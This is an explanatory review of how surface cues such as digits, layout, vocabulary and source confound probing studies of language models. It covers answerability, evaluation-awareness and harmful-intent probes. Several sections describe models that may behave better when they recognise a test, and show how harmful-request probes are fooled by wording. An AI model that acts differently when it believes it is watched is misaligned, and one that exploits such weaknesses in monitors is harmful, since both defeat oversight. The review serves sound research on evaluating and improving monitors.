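# Surface confounds in probing studies of language models

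## What a probe measures and how a surface cue can stand in for a concept

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. In language models, the probe learns to predict a label for each text, such as a word's part of speech or whether a question has an answer. When it predicts the label well, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the corresponding concept. A surface confound is a feature of the text, such as its length or the presence of a number, that correlates with the label in the data. The probe can then predict the label from that feature alone, so the conclusion may be false even when the probe scores well.

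Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Probes appealed to researchers because they gave some view inside opaque neural networks. Researchers have since probed for more abstract concepts, such as whether a question is answerable, a statement is true or an argument is valid. For these concepts, it is much harder to build a dataset in which the wording does not reveal the label.

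### Training and scoring

A language model breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own vector of numbers, often several thousand of them. This vector is the hidden state. A probing study runs labelled texts through the model and records the hidden state h at one layer, commonly for the last token of the prompt, because by that point the model has processed everything before it. The standard probe is logistic regression:

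p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that p serves as the probability that the label y is 1. Training picks the w and b that minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model stays fixed. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe's score measures how far along that direction a text lies. Some studies skip the fitting and subtract the mean hidden state of one class from that of the other, as Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) did in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*.

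Hidden states often have more dimensions than a study has examples, and a linear probe can then almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Because this makes the training score nearly uninformative, researchers report performance on held-out examples. Lavi and colleagues took 4,000 examples from each of their datasets, trained on 1,200, used 800 to choose settings such as the decision threshold, and tested on the remaining 2,000. Related items have to stay on the same side of the split, because near-copies in the training set can inflate the test score.

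Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, probed seven models for whether a mathematics problem is solvable and reported, for each model, a layer with high probing performance. If researchers use the same held-out items to choose the layer and to report its score, the score will be slightly too high, because the best-scoring layer owes its lead partly to chance. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, avoided this by choosing the layer on a separate split.

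A probe's accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, depends on how many examples each class has. The benchmark that Xiros and colleagues used contains 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable ones, so a rule that always answers "unsolvable" would be right 78% of the time. Many studies therefore report AUROC instead, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing and the constant rule both get 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. The probes of Xiros and colleagues got between 0.655 and 0.872, depending on the model.

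### Answerability, truth and validity

Lavi and colleagues call a question answerable if the passage paired with it contains enough information to answer it. In one of their examples, a passage about English architecture places the Norman period after the Anglo-Saxon and before the Early Gothic. The question of what came after Early Gothic is unanswerable from this passage, but changing "after" to "before" makes it answerable. Both questions are on topic and, apart from that one word, use the same vocabulary.

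*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) defines both truth, which it calls plausibility, and validity. A statement is true if it holds in the actual world, so "Some dogs are canines" is true and "Some dogs are cats" is false. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not any of these statements is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid in traditional syllogistic logic, which assumes that canines exist, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its premises and conclusion are all true.

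Answerability depends on how a question relates to the information supplied, validity on how a conclusion relates to its premises, and truth on how a statement relates to the world. These are structural concepts, and none of them can be determined from a single word or count. A surface cue, by contrast, is something a short program could detect without understanding the text.

### A rule that counts digits

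The answer to the arithmetic problem "Ana has 3 boxes with 4 pens each. How many pens?" is 12. Replacing "3" with "some" changes the structural property, because the quantities given no longer determine how many pens there are. It also removes a digit and adds the word "some".

Real datasets contain problems of this kind. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, had annotators turn ordinary word problems into unanswerable ones. In one of the rewritten problems, Jack receives "some" emails in the morning and definite numbers later in the day, and the question is how many more he received later than in the morning. This problem belongs to the ambiguous information category, which makes up 49% of their unanswerable problems.

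Suppose a researcher collects 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable problems like the pens example and counts the numerals in each. The counts below are invented.

| Invented counts | Two or more numerals | Fewer than two numerals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Unanswerable | 12 | 88 | 100 |

A rule that labels a problem "answerable" whenever it has at least two numerals involves no multiplication, reading or language model, but it is right on 92 + 88 = 180 of the 200 problems, or 90%. Its AUROC is also 0.90, counting ties as half. The rule fails when the number of numerals doesn't match whether the problem can be answered. For example, an answerable problem may say "Ana has three boxes", with a word in place of the digit, or an unanswerable one may mention Ana's 2 brothers as well as her 4 pens per box.

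A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 does better than the digit rule, so it has probably found something besides digits, but the score does not show how much of the probe's output still comes from them. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with a short calculation. Let T be 1 for answerable problems and 0 for the others, and let N be 1 for problems with two or more numerals and 0 for the rest. Compare a pure score, T, with a mixed score, T + 0.5N. The mixed score is 1 or 1.5 for answerable problems and 0 or 0.5 for unanswerable ones, so every answerable problem still ranks above every unanswerable one, and both scores have an AUROC of exactly 1. Yet if an answerable problem has exactly two numerals, rewriting "3 boxes" as "three boxes" lowers its mixed score from 1.5 to 1, even though the problem is just as answerable as before.

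Trained probes also show the effect. Klein trained probes to predict a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service, on data in which the reviewer's opinion of the food agreed with it 90% of the time. On one model, nine probes were statistically tied with the best in AUROC. Reversing only the opinion of the food moved their "service" scores, on average, by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service, depending on the probe.

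### Decoding, representing and using

Researchers draw claims of very different strength from a good probe score. The weakest is that the label can be decoded, meaning that some function of the hidden state predicts it on similar data. A good held-out score directly supports this claim, even if the probe relies on a confound. If digits predict answerability in a dataset and the hidden state encodes the digits, then answerability can be decoded from the hidden state in that dataset. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a high decoding score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation.

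The claim that a model represents answerability is stronger than the claim that its hidden states carry information about it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree treats them as standing for its age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the rings as an example of information without representation and argues that statistical dependence, however strong, is not enough, because some state must also play a role that depends on what it is about. Writers disagree on how much of a role to require. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that a system represents a property only if it uses the information to perform a task. A weaker requirement is enough for studying surface confounds. The hidden state should differ between answerable and unanswerable problems when digits, length and vocabulary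 are the same in both, a test that a digit detector fails.

A probe's score can also be too low because of how the researcher defines the label. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as the current player's own or the opponent's, a probe reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. The digit rule illustrates why the dataset matters.

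The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept in producing its output. Even a clean probe is weak evidence for this, since a hidden state can contain information that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from vision models that count objects. Probes decoded the count accurately from certain parts of the final layer, but swapping those activations between images did not change the model's answer. In a middle layer, swaps changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that a probe can properly be used to establish that information is present, but not to infer, on its own, that the model relies on it.

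Published papers often fail to distinguish these claims. Xiros and colleagues call their solvability probe a "knowledge" probe because they treat the benchmark's label as a proxy for what the model knows. They also intervene on the model, which is relevant to whether the model uses the information the probe detects. But predicting the benchmark's label is evidence of "knowledge of solvability" only if there is no easier way to predict that label, and an AUROC cannot establish that.

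### Two causes of a misleading score

One cause is a probe that is too powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. If the hidden state preserves the whole input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. In the pens example, a large neural probe might recover the words of the problem from the hidden state and compute whether the number of boxes is missing, even if the model had not. To measure this danger, Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on random labels. Selectivity is their term for the difference between a probe's score on the real task and its score on the random labels. A linear probe reduces the danger but does not eliminate it.

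The other cause is in the data, and using a simpler probe does not protect against it. When a cue predicts the label, the probe can succeed without memorizing examples or working anything out. The digits are in the text and the hidden state reflects them, so a single direction may be enough to read them off. Testing on held-out problems does not help either, because they come from the same collection and contain the same cue. Shen and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in grammar, where many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe can predict the part of speech by identifying the word.

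Klein used product reviews to test where this reliance comes from. In ordinary Amazon reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often when they are pleased (68%) and when they are not (66%), so words such as "I" and "my" don't indicate sentiment. Klein then selected training data in which 90% of negative reviews, and only 10% of positive ones, contained such words. After training on this data, adding or removing a self-reference without changing the opinion typically moved the sentiment score by 12 to 17% of the distance between the classes. With balanced training data, nearly all of that shift disappeared. A probe can therefore learn to rely on a cue that has no natural connection with the concept if the two occur together in its training examples, and whoever assembles those examples can cause this by accident.

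### How cues get into a dataset

A surface cue can stand in for a concept when the two classes come from different sources, as they often do. The SelfAware benchmark draws its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources and subject areas. Wagner found that a classifier given only the words of each question, with no access to a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.87 on this benchmark. Probes on hidden states reached 0.97 to 0.99.

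In the pens example, editing introduces the surface cue. A dataset builder starts from answerable problems and removes or contradicts something, which leaves traces such as a missing numeral, a vague word, or a shorter text. The unsolvable problems that Xiros and colleagues used were made this way.

Length and difficulty can introduce a cue even in unaltered text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that long solutions and solutions written with low confidence are wrong more often. A probe trained on many questions to predict whether the model's own answer is correct can therefore succeed by recognizing the hard questions.

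Finally, a second property may vary with the target. If a benchmark combines easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training data end, "the model answers correctly" and "the question is old" become nearly the same label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a correctness probe on such data as in effect a detector of dates. A question's age at least shows in its wording, but some confounds can't be reduced to a keyword or a count. For example, the truth of a sentence can vary with how likely it is as a piece of text, and the validity of an argument can vary with whether its conclusion is true. A check that looks only at which words occur may miss these confounds.

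## When the two classes come from different sources

Training a probe requires examples of both classes, and the easiest way to get them is to take each class from an existing collection. Unanswerable questions might come from a list of philosophical puzzles and answerable ones from a trivia quiz. Harmful requests might come from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from chat logs. A probe that sorts problems by type of reasoning might be trained on a separate benchmark for each type. The collections then differ in topic, genre and layout as well as in the target concept.

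If every positive example comes from one collection and every negative example from another, the label and the source are perfectly correlated. No score on that dataset can show which of them the probe has learned, and adding examples from the same collections doesn't help. The evidence has to come from a classifier given only the words, or from data in which the source doesn't predict the label.

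### The claim that hidden states encode answerability

Early work on answerability used datasets that avoid the crudest form of this problem. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that makes up an answer to an unanswerable question still encodes that the question is unanswerable. They tested three models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, on questions paired with passages from three reading-comprehension datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. For each model and dataset, they trained a logistic regression probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples, using the last-layer hidden state of the first token the model generated. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that the probe flags. With an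 ordinary prompt, F1 ranged from 75.5 to 90.4 out of 100.

For comparison, the same classifier trained on the model's initial embedding layer scored between 15.1 and 48.4. This baseline is weak because a token's vector in that layer depends only on which token it is, so the classifier had no access to the words of the question or the passage. The comparison therefore can't show whether those words would have been enough to separate the two classes.

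The way the data was built gives some protection. In Natural Questions, for example, the questions in both classes are real Google searches, but the passages were chosen differently. For answerable questions, Slobodkin and colleagues used the paragraph that annotators had marked as containing the answer. For unanswerable ones, they used software to pick the most similar unmarked paragraph from the same article. Probes trained on one of the three datasets also worked on the other two, less well but far above the embedding baseline. Slobodkin and colleagues took this as evidence of an abstract signal beyond the shallow features of any one dataset.

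They also used a projection to remove the signal from the hidden state of one model, Flan-UL2, so that no linear classifier could recover the label. On SQuAD 2.0, the model's own F1 at recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions it got exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the projection affected more than the model's handling of unanswerable questions.

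Lavi and colleagues extended this work to two newer models and four datasets of questions with passages. They compared candidate directions from different layers and token positions and chose the one that most raised the probability of the word "unanswerable" when added to the hidden state. Adding it at the highest strength they tried made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction clearly affects whether a model declines, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the model uses it to tell the two kinds of question apart, especially since Lavi and colleagues selected the direction for its effect on declining.

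Their transfer results are more informative. On datasets it was not trained on, a logistic regression detected far fewer unanswerable questions, with an average drop of 30.2 points, while the chosen directions lost only 7.4 points. Lavi and colleagues then applied the same directions to two benchmarks that have no passages. SelfAware includes questions with no definite answer, for example because scientists disagree or the matter is subjective, and CREPE includes questions that rest on a false assumption. With a decision threshold adjusted to each benchmark, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. Without the adjustment, it was 46 to 57 on SelfAware and 36 to 46 on CREPE. Lavi and colleagues derived the directions from other data, so the directions could not have been fitted to quirks of SelfAware. They could still pick up on SelfAware's wording, which is an unusually strong clue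 to whether a question is answerable.

### SelfAware and CREPE

On SelfAware, Wagner's bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC only about 0.1 below that of the probes on hidden states. This difference doesn't show how much of the probes' performance comes from the model's grasp of answerability rather than from vocabulary. Hidden states also encode word order, tone and topic, so a probe can outperform a bag-of-words classifier while still recognizing only the genre. The probe may also detect answerability in many questions that could be classified by their words alone.

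CREPE removes the difference in source because all its questions come from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators marked the questions that rest on a false presupposition, about a quarter of the total. Wagner took 500 questions with a false presupposition and 500 without, none longer than 300 characters. The ranges below cover five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

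| AUROC | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words on the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Logistic probe on the hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Classifier on the model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |

Directions computed by subtracting class means scored 0.74 to 0.78 on CREPE, somewhat better than the logistic probes. Both kinds of probe beat the bag of words by at least 0.10, and here the genre of the collection can't explain the margin. A different classifier using only surface cues might still score higher than the bag of words' 0.59, because a bag of words ignores word order and this one was trained on at most a thousand questions.

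The fall from 0.98 to about 0.7 also can't be attributed to the source alone, because CREPE both removes the difference in source and tests for a different property. A false assumption in a question about headlights is harder to notice than the open-endedness of a philosophical question, and Wagner acknowledges that the annotations are partly ambiguous. Even a probe that detected answerability perfectly might therefore score lower on CREPE. The drop is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure how much of the SelfAware score came from the difference in source.

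Testing probes on a different dataset gives a better idea of what remains. Probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, not far below probes trained on CREPE itself. In a further test on one small model, Gemma 2 2B, Wagner used templates to write factual questions about well-known countries and countries that don't exist. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on these questions, and a probe trained on them scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The invented names are a surface cue within the country questions, where the model's confidence in its answer alone scored 0.90. But the philosophical questions in SelfAware share no vocabulary with the country questions, so a probe trained on SelfAware could not have learned that cue. Something broader than vocabulary carried over, perhaps answerability or a more general property such as how unfamiliar the question is to the model.

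Wagner also ran tests that kept the form of the question fixed and changed only the country, for example asking for the capital of a famous country or of an obscure one such as Nauru. The label here marks countries for which the model can't be relied on to know the answer, which is different from the question having no answer. Detectors built on the internal activations of two models scored between 0.80 and 1.00, while the models' output confidence scored between 0.42 and 0.55. Fame is an obvious confound in these tests, but the internal signal still reached 0.96 on a subset of 30 groups of questions in which a measure of fame predicted nothing.

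Wagner concludes that the answerability signal is real and partly internal, but that most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware is specific to that benchmark and the part that transfers is moderate. A moderate signal can still be useful. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of the CREPE questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions the probe flagged, the rates were 42% and 14%. When the instruction was given equally often but at random, they were 26% and 20%.

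### Questions that nobody can answer

A question can be unanswerable because it leaves out a necessary fact, such as a quantity in a mathematics problem, or because nobody knows the answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent these cases separately. Their initial evidence was that, across six models, probes trained on SelfAware reached about 0.995 on SelfAware but only 0.46 to 0.57 on a set of unanswerable mathematics problems. This result is equally consistent with the models having a separate representation for things nobody knows and with the probes having learned to recognize the kind of text found in SelfAware, which would not help with mathematics.

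As a check, Kamiński and colleagues used a second dataset of the same type, KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions), and kept the questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactual situations. A TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the words of each question, scored 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. When trained on either dataset and applied to the other, it scored 0.89 to 0.91.

A classifier with no access to any language model also succeeds on both SelfAware and KUQ. It can do this because both datasets take their answerable questions from existing collections of factual questions and use a separate set of unanswerable ones, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" Researchers often treat success on a second dataset as a sign that a probe has learned more than the quirks of the first, but Kamiński and colleagues conclude that KUQ replicates SelfAware instead of controlling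 for its confound.

The SelfAware score of 0.94 is also well above Wagner's 0.87. The two classifiers used different word features, settings and samples of questions. A text-only score depends on the classifier as well as the data, so a low score can mean that the researcher didn't try a strong enough classifier.

Kamiński and colleagues next tried to subtract the words, a method known as residualization. Let h be the hidden state for a question and t its TF-IDF description. They fitted a linear map that predicts h from t on the training questions, and then replaced each hidden state with what the map failed to predict:

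h′ = h − (At + c)

Here A is the fitted matrix and c is a constant vector. A probe trained on h′ can no longer use any information that is a linear function of the word weights. Within SelfAware, such probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92. On the questions that the TF-IDF classifier misclassified, the separation was 0.98 to 0.99. Something that distinguishes the two classes therefore remains after the subtraction.

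The apparent separation from mathematics was less robust. After the subtraction, probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.77 to 0.80 on the mathematics problems in three of the six models, up from 0.51 to 0.55. In the other three they reached only 0.53 to 0.63. In the models that improved, the original probe had probably relied on vocabulary that mathematics problems lack. Removing that vocabulary would have forced the probe to use something the two kinds of question share.

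If models have a separate representation for things nobody knows, a probe trained on SelfAware should transfer better to KUQ than to mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues set a rule for this comparison in advance, and all six models satisfied it. But the rule compared transfer between SelfAware and KUQ after the words were subtracted with transfer to mathematics before they were subtracted. When the words were subtracted in both cases, only four models passed, one of them by 0.02.

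The answer also depended on which layer was probed and how the hidden states were scaled. At the layer selected for all six datasets, KUQ probes transferred poorly to mathematics in five of the six models, but at the layer selected for the original four datasets, three of the six crossed the threshold for successful transfer. Kamiński and colleagues also compared angles between directions in the space of hidden states. The direction for unknowable questions was separated from those for missing information in every model, but the gap vanished or reversed when they rescaled the space so that the hidden states varied equally in every direction. For these reasons, they call the question unresolved and say that settling it would require a dataset whose answerable and unanswerable questions use matching vocabulary.

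The scores of 0.81 to 0.92 need the same caution. TF-IDF ignores word order, so traces of genre can remain in h′. The subtraction can also remove part of the target concept, because the words and the concept are correlated in this dataset. The true contribution of answerability could therefore be higher or lower than these scores.

### Benchmark questions and ordinary chats

Layout can reveal the source even more plainly than vocabulary. Some researchers probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave better in tests than with users. The standard method is to train a probe to separate benchmark questions from user conversations. Benchmark questions often have lettered options or follow a fixed template, and users seldom write that way.

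Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied layout and context separately, using four groups of prompts. The first two were the usual classes, questions from three benchmarks and the opening messages of user chats from the ShareGPT collection. For the third, another language model rewrote chat requests as benchmark questions without saying that they were part of a test. The fourth was meant to be tests in casual form and used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue reasoning. Chat messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for benchmark questions, so Devbunova selected chats of matching length. The table shows the share of prompts in each group that probes on Llama 3.1 8B labelled as tests.

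| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmarks and chats only | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The probe trained in the usual way labelled almost every chat request as a test when the request was rewritten in a benchmark layout. Rewriting the same requests in an academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so formality was not the cue. Some of the rewritten questions accidentally included answers, which hid part of the effect. Removing these raised the share labelled as tests from 55–70% to about 95%.

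Training on all four groups largely corrected the error, and Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once the layout no longer predicts the label. The design doesn't fully support that conclusion, because both deployment groups derive from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so the source still predicts the label perfectly. A probe could reach these figures by recognizing ShareGPT's subject matter. The MuTual group is also an uncertain example of a test, since the first line of a casual conversation may contain no sign of one. Neither probe labelled a single prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as a test, although researchers wrote those prompts for testing. The experiment, which covers only one model, is good evidence that the usual probe depends on layout, but much weaker evidence that the corrected probe detects evaluation.

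Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided training on the difference in layout. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that state whether the model is talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator, then used it to separate user chats from the questions of MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In each of six models the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions did not reproduce the result. This is stronger evidence than a probe trained on the two collections would give, because benchmark layout did not influence the direction. The test still compares one collection with another, so differences in style or subject could contribute to the score. At several layers the AUROC was below 0.5, so the direction placed benchmark questions closer to "real user" than the actual chats.

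### Harmful and harmless requests

Developers use probes to detect harmful requests because reading a hidden state takes much less computation than running a second model. The training data usually pair a collection of harmful prompts with a collection of ordinary instructions. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reproduced the high scores reported for such probes, with accuracy above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections. They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same prompts. These classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Even at a model's first layer, where it has hardly begun to process the text, probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

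To find out which cues were responsible, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. In one rewritten prompt, the user asks how to make "a bread". Probes on three models still labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the instructions in the harmless versions of two datasets, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrased prompts. Phrasing alone was therefore often enough for the probes to label a request malicious.

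Part of that effect may come from the rewriting. Wang and colleagues asked for replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and the example in their instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Such odd sentences don't resemble ordinary instructions either, and paraphrasing would tend to make them natural again. A separate test on the XSTest benchmark doesn't have this weakness. XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python process, and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them.

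When asked directly whether a prompt was malicious, the same three models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, so the information needed to do better was available in the models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes, not the models, fail to understand harmfulness.

They also tested the probes on collections not used in training. On seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy was between 0% and 43% on two unseen sets of harmful prompts and 79% to 95% on an unseen set of harmless prompts. Larger models did not clearly do better. The probes failed as detectors, but the hidden states may still have separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each test set contains a single class, so its accuracy depends on where the scores fall relative to one fixed threshold. If all scores are lower in a new collection, accuracy on harmful prompts can drop to zero even if they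 all still score higher than every harmless prompt. Lavi and colleagues saw a shift of this kind with answerability, where adjusting the threshold alone raised F1 on SelfAware by as much as 25 points.

### What an AUROC near zero means

*The Illusion of Intent* reports AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Its probes for malicious intent had an AUROC of 1.0 on several models, but this fell below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed from the prompts. The paper interprets the drop as a collapse that reveals reliance on surface features rather than semantic reasoning.

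An AUROC below 0.10 means the probe separates the two classes well but ranks them in the wrong order. If the hidden states held no usable information about the label, the AUROC would be close to 0.5. An AUROC of 0.08 means that the harmless prompt scores higher than the malicious one in 92% of pairs. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so this probe would then score 0.92.

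A probe that counts words can produce such a reversal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each malicious prompt contains three telltale words, each harmless prompt contains one, and the probe's score is the count. The AUROC is 1. If an edit then deletes these words from the malicious prompts only, those prompts score zero, the harmless ones still score one, and the same probe has an AUROC of 0. Flipping its sign wouldn't make it detect intent, because it would then be detecting the deletions.

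The result is strong evidence that these probes relied on particular words. It provides little evidence about whether the hidden states encode intent, because a probe trained on other data might detect intent. The same reasoning applies to the layers where Heidari and colleagues' direction fell below 0.5. At those layers, the direction still tracked some difference between the two collections, but with the opposite sign to the one the 16 pairs had defined.

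### Probes that generalize better

Several groups have since tried to make probes for harmful requests depend less on such cues. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes training on pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary, and a small pilot study found that this made probes more robust on such pairs. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) deals with monitors that check a text continuously and raise false alarms over technical terms in legitimate biology questions. Its probe requires evidence from several parts of the text before it signals harm, so a single term is less likely to set it off.

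Better evaluation matters as much as better training. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train on all their collections except one and test on the one they left out, so a probe can't benefit from cues found only in that collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this test to classifiers of malicious prompts. Classifiers built on features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the hidden states scored about 8 percentage points lower than in ordinary held-out testing. In the stricter test, probes on the raw hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.838 for the sparse autoencoder features. The probes' score is far from the near-total failure that Wang and colleagues measured, although the two studies used different training data and measures.

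David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used the same kind of test with 13 benchmarks and models from three families. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the input, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUROC by up to about 4 points on average and improved it in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, the score rose from 81 to 91 out of 100. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no mention of harm, worked about as well as one that named the classes "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement doesn't depend on having attack-related words in the prompt.

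A probe can do worse on unseen data for reasons other than a shortcut. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin that found gaps of 8 to 16 points between ordinary and leave-one-dataset-out testing. In that work, features specific to individual datasets did not causally account for the gap. Collections of harmful prompts also differ in their definitions of harm and in the kinds of attack they contain, so a probe may do worse on a new one because the task has changed.

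In their own evaluation, David and Fomin compare the malicious prompts of each left-out dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts. The two classes still come from different sources, so a probe could benefit from whatever the malicious collections have in common besides malice. David and Fomin claim only that the instruction makes their probe's ranking carry over better to new datasets, not that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

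## When unanswerable or false examples are made by editing

Researchers can avoid differences between collections by editing examples of one class to make the other. They change an answerable problem so that it has no answer, or write a false version of a true statement. The two versions then share their topic and most of their words, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which collection a text came from. It may still succeed by detecting the edit, as the digit rule did in the pens example.

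An edited example has to differ from its original in some way, because two identical texts can't have different labels. The difference becomes a confound when edits leave the same kind of trace in many examples.

### Five ways to make a problem unanswerable

UMWP (Unanswerable Math Word Problem), a dataset by Sun and colleagues, contains 2,600 answerable and 2,600 unanswerable problems. Two annotators made the unanswerable ones by editing problems from four collections of word problems, and an edited problem was included only if three volunteers all judged it unanswerable. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) applied the same five kinds of edit to harder problems, many of them from mathematics competitions. OpenAI's language model o3-mini made the edits, and the resulting dataset is called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math).

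The table gives each kind's share of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, with an example that Song and colleagues showed to o3-mini. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Kind of edit | Share of UMWP | Example | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key information missing | 32% | "a 5-kilometer race" becomes "a race" | One numeral fewer, slightly shorter text |
| Ambiguous key information | 49% | "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles" | A vague word, a range or a negation, sometimes one numeral fewer |
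| Unrealistic conditions | 11% | A machine produces cans every 0 minutes instead of every 30 | A zero, a negative number or a fraction of something indivisible |
| Unrelated object | 4% | The question asks about Johnson's marbles instead of Alex's | A name that appears nowhere else in the problem |
| Question missing | 5% | "How old is Jennifer's sister now?" becomes "How?" | Shorter text with no full question |

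The first two kinds account for about four fifths of the unanswerable problems in UMWP. Both can remove a number but don't always do so; for example, the edited pebble problem still contains "20". One edit in SUM removes four numerals by replacing the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015} with a set of "some positive integers". Edits that create unrealistic conditions usually swap one number for another, so the count of numbers doesn't change.

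Song and colleagues tried to prevent the most obvious traces of editing. They told o3-mini to avoid phrases such as "unknown" and "missing", and let it decline when no edit suited the problem, since a forced change might produce something as conspicuous as "25:15 o'clock". But these rules don't stop the edits from removing numbers, and deleting key information from a mathematics problem will often mean deleting a number.

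Editing can also produce wrong labels, because an edited problem is labeled unanswerable even if the edit failed to make it so. When Song and colleagues checked samples by hand, they judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits correct. If the other 13% of problems still have an answer, a perfect detector of answerability would rank them with the answerable problems and reach an AUROC of only about 0.93, while a detector of edits could reach 1. Song and colleagues avoided such errors in their test set by including only problems that people had verified.

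### Probes for solvability

ReliableMath, a benchmark used in two 2026 probing studies, also pairs solvable problems with edited versions that either lack essential information or contain a contradiction. In one edited problem, the solver must count the license plates that have two different letters and two different digits, but the two letters must also be the same. Removing information usually shortens a problem and introducing a contradiction often lengthens it, so length alone might not separate solvable from unsolvable problems well. A probe could still learn to detect the traces of both kinds of edit.

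Xiros and colleagues had each model reason through a problem in writing and took hidden states from 20 evenly spaced tokens of the response. They trained one probe to predict the benchmark's label and another to predict the model's verdict. The verdict is whether the response treats the problem as unsolvable, as judged by another language model. For the three models with "R1" or "Thinking" in their names, which reason at length before responding, the scores cover only the final response.

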